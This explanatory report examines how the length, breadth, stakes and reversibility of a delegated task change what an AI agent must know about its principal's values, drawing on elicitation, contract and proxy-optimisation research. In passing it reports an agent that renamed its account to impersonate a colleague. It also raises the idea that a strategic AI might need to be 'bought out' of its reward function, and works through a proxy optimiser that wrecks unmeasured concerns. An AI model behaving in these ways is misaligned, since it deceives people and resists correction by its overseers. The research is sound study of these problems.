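# How horizon, breadth, stakes and reversibility affect what an AI agent must know about its principal's values

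## Four features of a delegated task and three ways to need more knowledge

A delegated agent is an AI system that makes choices and takes actions for a person or organisation, its principal, without asking for approval of each one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority and responsibility. The principal's values matter because of this transfer of authority. Someone who tells an agent to reorder the household's printer paper has probably not said how much to pay or whether recycled stock is worth a surcharge, and the agent will settle both points whether or not it asks.

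To settle them well, the agent needs to know some of what the household cares about, but usually far from all of it. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a paper on software that decides for its users, points out that the best decision rarely depends on all of a person's preferences. How the person would feel about an outcome doesn't affect the decision if that outcome cannot happen in the case at hand. For example, the household may have strong views on recycling, but the agent doesn't need to know them if the only shop that delivers sells one kind of paper. Value knowledge here therefore means only what the agent knows of the principal's preferences that could change which action it takes.

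Boutilier also assumes that the user's preferences don't change while the software learns about them. The rest of this report assumes the same of every principal. Their preferences are settled and stable, and only the agent's knowledge of them is limited.

People often say that "open-ended" tasks require an agent to know more about its principal's values, but "open-ended" can mean several things. Tomašev and colleagues use "open-ended delegation" to mean giving an agent authority to break up an objective and pursue sub-goals, as opposed to "atomic execution" of a narrow and strict specification. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on writing requirements for agent software, cites advice from OpenAI and Anthropic to keep agents for genuinely open-ended tasks, and treats irreversible or high-stakes actions as a separate reason not to use an agent. In ordinary talk,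 the word may also mean that a job lasts for months or affects every part of someone's life.

### Horizon, breadth, stakes and reversibility

Horizon is how long a task runs, and researchers measure it in ways that do not agree. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down, finds benchmarks using interaction length, tool calls, reasoning steps and episode duration as incompatible stand-ins for it. Three senses bear on value knowledge:

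- **Decisions.** Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between start and completion.
- **Elapsed time.** This is the plain calendar sense, from the instruction to the last action.
- **Look-ahead.** An agent may weigh consequences a long or a short way into the future. Theorists often model this with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward the later it arrives. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.95 plans no further than about 20 cycles ahead.

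An agent can make thousands of decisions while looking one step ahead, or make a single decision, such as choosing a pension fund, while looking thirty years ahead. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but it changed only two things in the outside world, the account name and the message. "No single step count defines a long task", they conclude. They also separate the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, because repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. The required count is the one to use, because the extra sixty operations raise no new question about anybody's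 values.

The 50% time horizon, the best-known measure with "horizon" in its name, differs from all of these. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the time skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Their organisation, the evaluator METR, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically work several times faster than people. A rising time horizon means that agents can do harder work, but it doesn't show whether people leave them alone for longer.

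Breadth is how many of the principal's separate concerns the agent's actions affect. A concern is one feature of the world that the principal cares about, such as cost, health or privacy. Decision theorists call this an attribute. Breadth is different from difficulty. Proving a hard theorem may affect only one of the principal's concerns, while choosing a seating plan for a wedding affects a dozen.

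Stakes are the difference in value to the principal between the best and worst results the agent could bring about, before any correction. Reversibility is how easily, quickly and fully someone can restore the earlier state after an action.

The words "before any correction" keep stakes separate from reversibility. If stakes meant the damage left after correction, any action with an easy and complete remedy would be low-stakes by definition, and "high-stakes but reversible" would be a contradiction. Nobody could ask whether stakes or reversibility does more to raise the knowledge an agent needs, because the two would be a single feature.

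Definitions of "stakes" sometimes include other features of a task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a "low-stakes" setting by how much damage AI systems can do before people retrain them, so his definition depends partly on the speed of correction. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of about 250,000 conversations with an AI assistant, combines stakes with reversibility in a single scale. Its bottom tier holds tasks that are private and fully reversible, and its top tier, "high stakes", holds tasks that are irreversible *or* have major public, financial or legal impact. That scale may be sensible for sorting conversations, but taken literally it puts the permanent deletion of one blurry screenshot in the same tier as a lawsuit.

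Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, with separate entries for duration, criticality (how bad failure would be) and reversibility. They also list subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than fact, which comes closest to the need for value knowledge. Their example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, where they expect a human to have to specify values and give repeated feedback. A draft logo is quick and cheap to make and easy to throw away, but the designer still has to know the client's taste rather well. If duration, criticality and reversibility together determined how much an agent must know, the entry for subjectivity would be redundant. However, the list is only a record of how they divide up the subject, not a measurement. It also has no entry for breadth. The closest entries are complexity (difficulty,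 often tied to the number of sub-steps) and contextuality (how much outside state and history the task draws on), but neither measures how many concerns a task involves.

Experimenters can separate the features too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how far students trust an AI agent, used five tasks that varied in privacy exposure, severity of consequences and reversibility. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, which the student could not take back. Another was to compare three internship offers on salary, commute, remote working and projects. The student could safely ignore that recommendation, but the agent had to read the student's preferences to make a good one.

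All four features are properties of the task. The agent has its own properties, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) names autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) treats autonomy, the share of decisions an agent makes without a person, as separate from horizon. Ordering paper for three years is the same task whether a person approves every order or none.

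### One change at a time

The printer paper task is the baseline. The agent makes one decision about one box, the household cares about price and quality, a poor choice wastes a few pounds, and the shop accepts returns. Each of the other tasks in the table changes one feature and keeps the rest about the same.

| Task | Horizon | Breadth | Stakes | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder printer paper once | One decision | Price, quality | A few pounds | Shop accepts returns |
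| Reorder it for three years | Eighteen decisions over three years | Price, quality | A few pounds an order | Shop accepts returns |
| Plan one family weekend | A handful of decisions, two days | Money, health, faith, friendships | A better or worse weekend | Free cancellation |
| Take the highest of three otherwise identical cash offers for a house | One decision | Money | Tens of thousands of pounds | Two weeks to withdraw |
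| Permanently delete a folder of old screenshots | One decision | Clutter, keepsakes | Small | None |

An agent that orders a household's paper for three years needs the same few facts as it would for one order, as long as the household's preferences are settled. If the household wants the cheapest white paper this January, it will also want it in the last January of the three years.

The weekend lasts only two days, but the agent needs to know much more. It needs to know whether the family worships on Saturday or Sunday, who cannot eat nuts, which friends are no longer speaking to each other, and how expensive a hotel can be before it becomes a worry rather than a treat. Knowing one of these facts does not help the agent work out the others.

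The house sale involves more money than all the other tasks put together, but the agent needs to know almost nothing about the seller's values to handle it. The offers are identical except in price, so the agent has to know only that the seller prefers more money to less. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) studies the general form of this shortcut, in which a planner can sometimes prove that one plan is worse than another without knowing the person's full preferences, provided those preferences meet certain conditions. The condition here, that the seller prefers more money, is very mild. If the middle bidder would keep the garden the seller planted and the top bidder would pave it, the agent would also have to know how much the garden is worth to the seller, even though the amount of money at stake is the same.

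In the screenshots case, the agent only needs to find out whether anyone wants anything in the folder, but it has to be fairly sure of the answer.

The examples don't separate the features perfectly. Eighteen orders put eighteen times as much money at risk as one, and planning a weekend takes more decisions than ordering a box of paper. But the difference between a few pounds and a few dozen is a small confound compared with the amount at stake with the house.

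### Scope, precision and confidence

An agent needs to know more for the weekend than for the paper, and more for the screenshots too, but it does not need more of the same thing. A simple model of preferences helps to tell the kinds of "more" apart. Suppose the value of an outcome to the principal is a weighted sum:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the level of one attribute, and each w is a trade-off weight that determines how much of one attribute the principal would give up for a unit of another. An agent can need to know more about the principal's values in three ways.

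*Scope* is how many of the attributes are on the agent's list. A weekend planner that has never heard of the family's faith has a gap in scope, and care over the hotel budget won't fill it. *Precision* is how finely the agent knows the weights. "They would pay between £1 and £1.50 extra for recycled paper" is more precise than "they would pay a little extra". *Confidence* is how small the chance is that the agent is wrong, either because a true weight lies outside its estimated range or because an attribute is missing from its list. An agent that is 90% sure nobody wants the screenshots knows the same proposition as one that is 99.9% sure, but perhaps only the second should delete them.

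Precision trades off against confidence. An agent can be almost certain that a household would pay between nothing and £100 extra for recycled paper, but that range is too wide to guide a purchase. More precise knowledge does not always improve a decision, either. It is most likely to change the choice when two options are nearly tied, which is also when choosing the wrong one matters least. Any measure of how much an agent needs to know must therefore include how much worse its decisions would be without that knowledge.

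### When the agent knows enough

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, supply a test that does this. Their system advised pregnant women on prenatal diagnosis, where the available tests carry a risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often recommended testing to every woman over 35, in effect using one set of preferences for all of them. The model showed that the best choice depended heavily on how a particular woman regarded a miscarriage and the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. The system therefore held a probability distribution over the preferences she might have, asked her a question, updated the distribution, and repeated this until the expected loss fell below a threshold:

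expected loss = average, over the preferences the principal might have, of (value of the action that is best for those preferences − value of the action the agent would take now)

Both values inside the bracket come from the same possible set of preferences. The agent knows enough when the expected loss is below a tolerance set in advance.

Suppose the plain paper costs £30 and the recycled paper £32, and the agent thinks the household would pay between nothing and £3 extra for recycled, with every figure equally likely. The average is £1.50, which is less than the £2 difference, so the agent buys plain. There is a one in three chance that the true figure is above £2 and the agent has chosen wrongly. The average loss in those cases is 50p, so the expected loss is about 17p. If the tolerance is 50p, the agent knows enough to place the order.

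This separates knowledge that a task requires from knowledge that is only worth having. A task requires a piece of knowledge if the expected loss without it exceeds the tolerance. The knowledge is worth having if its value of information, the expected gain from learning it before deciding, exceeds the cost of finding out. Asking "would you pay £2 more for recycled?" would remove the whole 17p of expected loss, since the answer settles which box to buy. (Chajewska and colleagues prove a similar result, that under their assumptions the most informative question is at a point where two strategies tie.) So the question is worth asking only if the interruption costs the household less than 17p, and for most people it costs more. Boutilier makes the same distinction when he says that even relevant information can be safely ignored if it costs more than it gives.

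It also matters whether a tolerance applies to each order or to the whole task. Over eighteen orders, the same uncertainty costs about £3. The agent still knows enough if the 50p tolerance applies to each order, but it has to ask if the 50p is for the whole three years. One answer will then serve for all eighteen boxes.

The average loss can be small even when the worst possible loss is large. Wang and Boutilier use a stricter standard, minimax regret. The agent finds the largest loss each action could cause, given everything it still considers possible, and picks the action for which that loss is smallest. Buying plain could cost the household at most £1 (if recycled is worth £3 to them), and buying recycled could cost £2 (if they do not care at all). Plain is the better choice under either standard, but £1 is over the 50p tolerance, so under minimax regret the agent should ask first. The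 prenatal study measured loss on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome and 1 the best. At the looser of two tolerances, the average loss after the last question was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the mother's age, but the worst single loss was 0.28.

Researchers measure value knowledge by how many trade-off weights an agent must know and how precisely, by how many questions it must ask, or in bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses bits to measure the information that an agent's proxy objective, the stand-in goal it pursues, carries about the true one. These measures can make the same task look very different. The prenatal model had 108 possible outcomes, which a structured version of the preferences reduced to 27 parameters, but the system needed on average only 2.3 to 3.9 questions at the looser tolerance and 5.9 to 9.0 at the tighter one. Those averages come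 from the recorded preferences of only 51 women. They also depend on the system starting each interview with a distribution learned from other women facing the same decision. The question count excludes this prior knowledge because it measures only what the agent had to learn from its current principal.

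## The case that a longer horizon needs more knowledge of values

Longer tasks tend to involve plans that reach further ahead, events that the instructions don't cover, and small preferences that come up again and again. The case that a longer horizon needs more knowledge of values rests on these features. They involve different senses of "horizon", so an argument based on one can succeed where an argument based on another fails. Ordering printer paper for three years takes the same few facts as ordering it once, but most long tasks are more complicated. The example favors those who doubt that horizon matters, because the agent repeats one choice, never has to plan, and encounters nothing that the household failed to foresee.

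### Plans that reach further than the principal's own

The argument about look-ahead comes from Paul Christiano. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, he describes two extremes of what it could mean for an AI system to learn what someone wants.

*Narrow value learning* means learning the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. The system may correct what she would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace her short-term goals with very different ones. *Ambitious value learning* means learning her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that the system could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Such a system might spend months or years on subgoals she would never have chosen, because it predicts that they will serve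 what she really wants.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to help her win a promotion. She has already worked out, more or less, that the promotion fits what she wants from the next twenty years, and a narrow agent can rely on her judgment. An agent that considers whether she should retrain as a nurse instead sets aside that subgoal, which summarized what she values. It therefore has to know why she wanted the promotion (money, standing, the chance to live near her parents) and how she would trade one of these against another.

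Christiano worries that narrow learning may not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make significantly better long-term plans than humans can. People will eventually want to use those plans, including ones that no person would have thought of, and this goes well beyond correcting obvious mistakes in human plans.

The ambitious kind of knowledge is also extensive. It includes questions on which people are uncertain and often inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, as well as population ethics, unforeseen technologies and which kinds of creatures matter. Christiano considers it unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power, and he doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many of these cases. The assumption that preferences are settled removes that doubt, but the agent must still extend what it knows about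 someone to situations she has never faced.

Nevertheless, he thinks the narrow approach goes further than it first appears, for three reasons:

- **Instrumental goals.** People have fairly clear goals that serve almost any long-term aim, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use, acquiring resources, and understanding the world better. An agent could pursue these with all its ingenuity and leave the results in its principal's hands. It would need a robust grasp of "meaningful control", but not her views on the far future, and it could go on asking her questions as circumstances changed.
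- **Process.** An agent that cannot infer what someone wants in the distant future may still know enough about her to help her think it through, for example by catching errors in her deliberation. What she concludes after long reflection could then serve as the definition of what she values.
- **Bootstrapping.** People with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves. If so, an assistant that helps with their short-term goals may be all they need.

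The first reason applies fairly well to a pension, because making a saver's money grow helps her whether she plans to sail round the world or endow a chapel. It applies less well when the agent has to choose between resources. If one fund pays more at 65 and another lets her withdraw money at 55, the agent needs to know whether she hopes to retire early, which is a fact about her long-term plans. Learning about her instrumental goals reduces how much the agent has to know about her final ones, but the relative value of two resources still depends on what she wants them for.

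Christiano's worry also depends on how much freedom the agent has, as well as how far ahead it looks. An agent could project the returns on two pension funds for thirty years, find that they differ only in their fees, and choose the cheaper one knowing almost nothing about the saver. An agent needs ambitious knowledge when it both looks far ahead and is free to replace its principal's subgoals with its own. Christiano offers arguments but no measurements, and he says that researchers don't yet understand very well how narrow learning bears on the larger problem.

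### Events that the instructions don't cover

Subgoals can also become outdated while the values behind them stay the same. Suppose the household buys paper mainly because the daughter prints her coursework, and in the second year she leaves for university. An agent that knows only "keep paper in stock" will keep buying more than the household needs. The longer the order runs, the more likely such a change becomes.

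In *The Nature of the Firm*, a classic explanation of why companies exist, Coase (1937) argued that because forecasting is difficult, a longer supply contract makes it "less possible, and indeed, the less desirable" for the buyer to specify what the supplier should do. The supplier may not mind which of several courses it takes, but the choice matters to the buyer, who doesn't yet know which one he will want. So the contract sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer decides the details later. In Coase's account, an employment contract works the same way, with the employee agreeing to follow directions within certain limits.

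Coase added that the problem matters more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can state the main items in advance and leave only minor details open. This helps to explain why the paper order, a contract for three years of white A4, is so undemanding. Most of the work that people want to give to AI agents looks more like three years as somebody's personal assistant, which is a contract for labour.

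Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. Economists compare real contracts with an ideal called the *complete contingent contract*, which is enforceable and specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the reward function plays the same role because it assigns a value to every action in every state. But people can't write either one in full. Even a simple contract like "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

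The reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to reward functions. People cannot think of everything, and thinking and drafting take time and money. Some conditions are useless in a contract because no court could verify them, much as some objectives are useless in a reward function because nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

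The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to face an event that its principal's instructions don't cover. If the chance of such an event is 5% in any month, the chance of at least one over 36 months is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%.

However, more events don't always call for more knowledge. If the usual shop runs out of paper, a strike holds up deliveries, and then the price doubles, the agent has met three contingencies, but all of them turn on how much the household would pay to avoid a week without paper. One trade-off weight settles all three. A personal assistant whose principal has a bereavement, a job offer and a quarrel with a neighbour in the same three years needs to know something new each time. The second agent needs more knowledge because the events affected more of its principal's concerns, and they could have affected just as many in a single bad week. (The harm from a concern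 that the agent has missed altogether may also grow the longer it runs, but that argument starts from a gap in breadth.)

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies incomplete contracting to language models and gives another reason to separate incompleteness from length. A complete contract would have to define the right behaviour and reward for every input-output pair, which is infeasible in practice, according to the paper. A single question and its answer make up one such pair, so the variety of things people might ask makes the instructions incomplete even before any time has passed.

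There is also a standard remedy, *planned renegotiation*. Parties who could write a fuller contract sometimes sign an incomplete one and plan to revise it, because they know little at the start and expect to learn more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list planned iteration on rewards as the AI counterpart, in which a designer deploys a system with an incomplete objective and improves it as information comes in. They treat this as a choice about risk, weighing the harm the system could do in the meantime against the option of waiting until its designers know more.

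For a delegated task, renegotiation means that the principal answers questions when they arise. This removes much of the force of the argument from contingencies. The agent may learn a lot about the household over three years, but it needs to know very little of it on the first day. From the start, it does need to recognise when something has happened that its instructions don't cover and that the principal might care about. That is also knowledge of values, though of a coarser kind. When the daughter leaves, for example, the agent needs to know only that the household might no longer want paper, since it can ask.

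In the economists' account, renegotiation has a cost because the party that gains from the old terms may demand payment to accept new ones, and the old contract is the starting point for bargaining. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful AI system acting strategically might likewise have to be "bought out" of its original reward function. They add that uncertainty may help, because an agent that treats its reward function as an estimate has a reason to seek its principal's corrections.

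A more ordinary failure is asking at the wrong time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should stop for clarification, describes agents that take tens to hundreds of actions with little oversight and must repeatedly choose whether to continue or ask. It cites the failure analysis of another benchmark, LHAW, which found that agents asked at inappropriate points in their work. If an agent asks too late, the principal can't renegotiate, so the agent would have needed to know the answer in advance.

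Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on a different remedy, which is to build agents that can predict what a community would condemn. In their example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk round the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because law and custom add implied terms. She expects to pay for the breakage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she ignores them. An agent with that ability to predict could fill many gaps in its reward function without asking anyone.

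If this works, it further weakens the link between the length of a task and how much the agent must know about its principal's values. Knowing how people regard broken vases is knowledge of a community's norms rather than of a particular principal, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning such norms as a separate research programme from learning preferences. The same understanding of norms serves the agent throughout a job, however long. But that understanding has to be flexible. The boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to the patients who need the equipment. And the agent can't learn from community norms whether this household would pay extra for recycled paper.

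### Small preferences that come up again and again

The recycled paper question, which was worth about 17p an order, illustrates the third argument. If interrupting the household is as bad as losing 60p, the question is worth asking only when the answer will apply to at least four orders.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, turn this into a method for web agents that serve the same person over many tasks. Their example is an airline passenger's preferred seat. Asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15, in units where a perfectly done task is worth 1, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking expects a net loss of 0.10 from asking, so it never asks, even if it books a hundred flights. Over four bookings, though, the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once gives a net gain of 0.05.

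They call the problem of choosing such questions Active Preference Acquisition, and they value a missing preference *m* by its total effect on later tasks:

value of asking about m = E[ΔU(next task; m) + … + ΔU(last task; m)] − C(m)

ΔU is how much better the agent would do a task if it knew *m*, and it is zero for tasks where *m* is irrelevant. E is the average over the tasks that might arise. C is the burden of asking, which combines the user's effort with the risk of disclosing something personal, and the user bears it only once. If each relevant task gains the same amount g, the question is worth asking when the expected number of relevant tasks exceeds C/g. In the seat example, C/g is 0.15/0.05 = 3, so the agent should ask if it expects to book more than three flights. As Wang and colleagues say, this result is an elementary consequence of their definitions, but it proves that repetition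 alone can make it worth learning something about a user's values.

To measure how often this happens, they built a simulation with 16 families of task, such as booking flights, choosing gifts and arranging meetings, spread over travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work. Each simulated user had 27 attributes, about half of them initially hidden from the agent. Some attributes, such as a favourite colour, sounded personal but never affected any task. The agent could ask about attributes, up to a limit for each interaction, and the user either answered or refused. The simulation contained every user's true preferences, so it could score exactly how well the agent had done each task.

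The method estimates how much each missing preference would change the agent's choices on sample tasks, multiplies that by the expected frequency of such tasks, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The main comparison was with an agent that asked only when the answer's benefit on the current task would outweigh that penalty.

At a horizon of 20 tasks, 34.4% of the valuable missing preferences that fitted the budget were worth asking about only because of reuse. The agent that valued only the current task acquired 5.1% of these (10 out of 198), and the reuse method acquired 80.3%. The difference in results, after subtracting the cost of the questions, was smaller and less regular:

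| Tasks served | Mean advantage of counting reuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.011 |
| 3 | −0.021 |
| 5 | −0.004 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.175 |

None of these differences is statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of comparisons, but the growth in the advantage from one task to twenty is. At ten tasks, the method raised the total only from 6.66 to 6.76, a little over 1%. It does slightly worse at one task because, as built, it counts only tasks that haven't yet arrived.

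Agents that learned more sometimes scored lower. Over ten tasks, an agent that asked about everything it was allowed to had a net score of 4.92, against 6.29 for an agent that never asked anything. It asked the average user more than thirteen questions, and nearly three-quarters of them concerned attributes that never affected a task. An agent that let a language model pick the facts "most worth knowing" also scored lower than the agent that never asked, partly because it asked about every irrelevant attribute.

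A longer horizon made indiscriminate questions less wasteful. Among users with preferences worth asking about only because the answers could be reused, asking everything did worse than asking nothing by 1.30 over ten tasks and by 0.28 over twenty. The two groups of users weren't identical, but we would expect this result if an agent has to ask each question only once and may use the answer for years.

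The most direct evidence for the horizon argument is the number of preferences worth acquiring. Across the 180 test users, doubling the number of tasks from ten to twenty raised that number by about a third, from 430 to 576, or from about 2.4 to 3.2 per user. Even these counts may be too high, because an ideal agent in the simulation, which knew the hidden answers and the actual future tasks, acquired only 44.9% of the preferences whose value depended on reuse, yet gained more from them than the reuse method did. The ideal agent never needed to acquire one of these preferences before the first task that used it, so a long horizon gave it no reason to learn them early.

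Knowledge can be worth having without being required for a task, and the simulated agent could complete every task without asking anything. Among users with reuse-dependent preferences, the agent that never asked fell behind the ideal agent by about 0.085 per task over ten tasks (0.85 in total) and 0.09 per task over twenty (1.8 in total). As with the paper orders, it matters whether the principal's tolerance applies to each task or to the total. If the principal tolerates a loss of 0.1 per task, the agent knows enough without asking in both cases, but if the limit is a total loss of 1, it knows enough for ten tasks and not for twenty. So reuse can turn knowledge worth having into required knowledge, but only under a limit on the total. This doesn't depend on errors compounding from one decision to the next, because the losses just add up.

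The simulation has other limits. Its users always answered clearly when they answered at all, and one fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, did all the forecasting and proposing. It also measures horizon as the number of separate tasks done for one person, so the results do not show what happens within a single long task.

More importantly for the case for horizon, breadth grew along with length, because twenty tasks drawn from five areas of life are more varied than one. Between ten tasks and twenty, the number of preferences worth acquiring rose by 146. Preferences that depended on reuse made up 107 of that increase, and preferences that a single task could justify made up the other 39. Repeating the same task would not have added those 39, because they became worth knowing when a new task came along in which they mattered. Some of the 107 may also have needed a mixture of tasks, since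 a preference about prices or meeting times can be useful in several kinds of errand.

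## The case that breadth matters most

In the errand simulation, twenty tasks required extra knowledge partly because they were varied. The case for breadth is that variety matters most. Each additional concern that an agent's actions affect adds at least one number to learn, and often several, because how much a person cares about one thing can depend on how another is going. Decision theorists worked out in the 1970s how quickly the count can grow.

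### Counting the weights

A weighted sum of n attributes has n weights, but only their ratios affect a choice, so n − 1 weights are free. For a family weekend that affects money, health, faith and friendships, the planner would have to learn three numbers.

However, a weighted sum assumes that an hour in the car is equally bad for the family whatever else is happening. Suppose they would normally pay £10 to save an hour's drive, but £60 if their daughter is feeling sick. They always prefer to pay less and drive less, but the rate at which they trade one for the other depends on her health, so the planner can't learn a single price for an hour and apply it everywhere.

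The property missing here is called *preferential independence*. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines a group of attributes as preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group stays the same whatever values the rest are fixed at. For the family, cost and driving time each meet this condition alone but not as a pair, because the family's ranking of a cheap, distant option against an expensive, nearby one reverses when the daughter is ill.

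*Utility independence* is the same condition applied to gambles. It is stronger because a sure outcome is a gamble with no uncertainty, so any group that fails the condition for sure outcomes also fails it for gambles.

These conditions decide which formula can describe a person's preferences, and the formula decides how many weights there are to learn. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides on the standard textbook by Keeney and Raiffa, sets out the main cases:

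- **Additive.** The person's attitude to a gamble depends only on the odds for each attribute separately, and not on which results arrive together. A weighted sum is then enough.
- **Multiplicative.** Every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest. Attributes may interact, but one extra constant governs all the interactions.
- **Multilinear.** Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, but groups need not be. The formula has a separate constant for every combination of attributes, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 constants before fixing the scale.

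Intermediate forms keep some interactions and drop others. *A Fractional Hypercube Decomposition Theorem for Multiattribute Utility Functions* derives the independence condition needed for each of a family of such forms. A natural one to count keeps the interactions between pairs of attributes and drops those among three or more.

| Form | Free weights | 3 attributes | 12 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
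| Additive | n − 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Multiplicative | n | 3 | 12 |
| Pairwise interactions | n + n(n − 1)/2 − 1 | 5 | 77 |
| Multilinear | 2ⁿ − 2 | 6 | 4,094 |

With three attributes, the choice of functional form hardly matters, because the principal can easily answer six questions. With twelve, it determines whether learning the principal's preferences takes hours or years. The daughter's carsickness rules out the forms in the first two rows of the table, because both require every pair of attributes to be preferentially independent of the others.

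The count can go even higher than 4,094. If the family likes a late dinner when friends are coming and an early one when they are alone, dinner time fails the test on its own, and the multilinear form doesn't apply either. The counts also leave out the shape of each attribute's scale, such as whether the second hour of driving is worse than the first.

### When the agent's list is incomplete

All of this assumes that the agent at least knows which concerns to weigh. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when it doesn't. Their model has five parts:

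1. The world has L attributes that the principal cares about, and more of each is better. The principal's utility U rises continuously with every one of them.
2. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s of the world are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit an agent can only increase one attribute by reducing another.
3. Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
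4. The principal gives the agent a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The proxy rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the others.
5. The agent changes the world gradually, and given enough time it pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the agent could reduce that attribute a little more and use what that frees to increase an attribute the proxy includes, raising the proxy further.

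An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, though, and Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is. The theorem assumes that for any utility level u, however low, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Then for any such u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is some level B such that, if the omitted attribute's floor lies below B, fully optimising the proxy reduces the principal's utility to u or lower. If the compactness condition fails, this harm is no longer guaranteed.

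Compactness roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Someone who values two attributes equally, and can always exchange one for the other at one to one, doesn't meet this condition. An agent could keep increasing the first at the expense of the second forever without making her worse off, as long as it wasted nothing. Most people aren't like that, since they would give up some sleep for money but not all of it.

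Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this precise with a quantity they call *sensitivity*, which is how much utility an attribute adds per unit of the resource it uses up:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

They prove that the compactness condition holds if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, if each attribute's sensitivity keeps falling towards zero as the agent supplies more of that attribute, and if every attribute always uses at least a minimum amount of the resource.

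The second of those conditions matters for the argument about breadth. The omission does unlimited harm even if the principal's utility is a plain sum, with no interaction between concerns. The large counts of weights depend on concerns interacting in the principal's mind, but here the concerns only need to compete for the same money, time or attention.

### Four attributes and a fixed budget

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is the sum of the four, and resources limit the sum of their squares to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer puts only A and B in the proxy.

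Suppose the system starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), then raises A and B together and takes equally from C and D, using the whole budget throughout. The starting values are illustrative, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell specify only that the system begins with high diversity and well-being.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
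| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.78 | 2 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| Proxy's optimum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The sensitivities explain the rise and the fall. For this constraint, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start that is 0.25 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so the system is moving resources from C and D, where they do little good, to A and B, where they do a lot. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, so no exchange can improve the outcome, and continuing the same exchanges makes it worse.

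The designer would have trouble noticing this from the proxy, which rises throughout. True utility falls below its starting level only during roughly the last 6% of the proxy's total gain.

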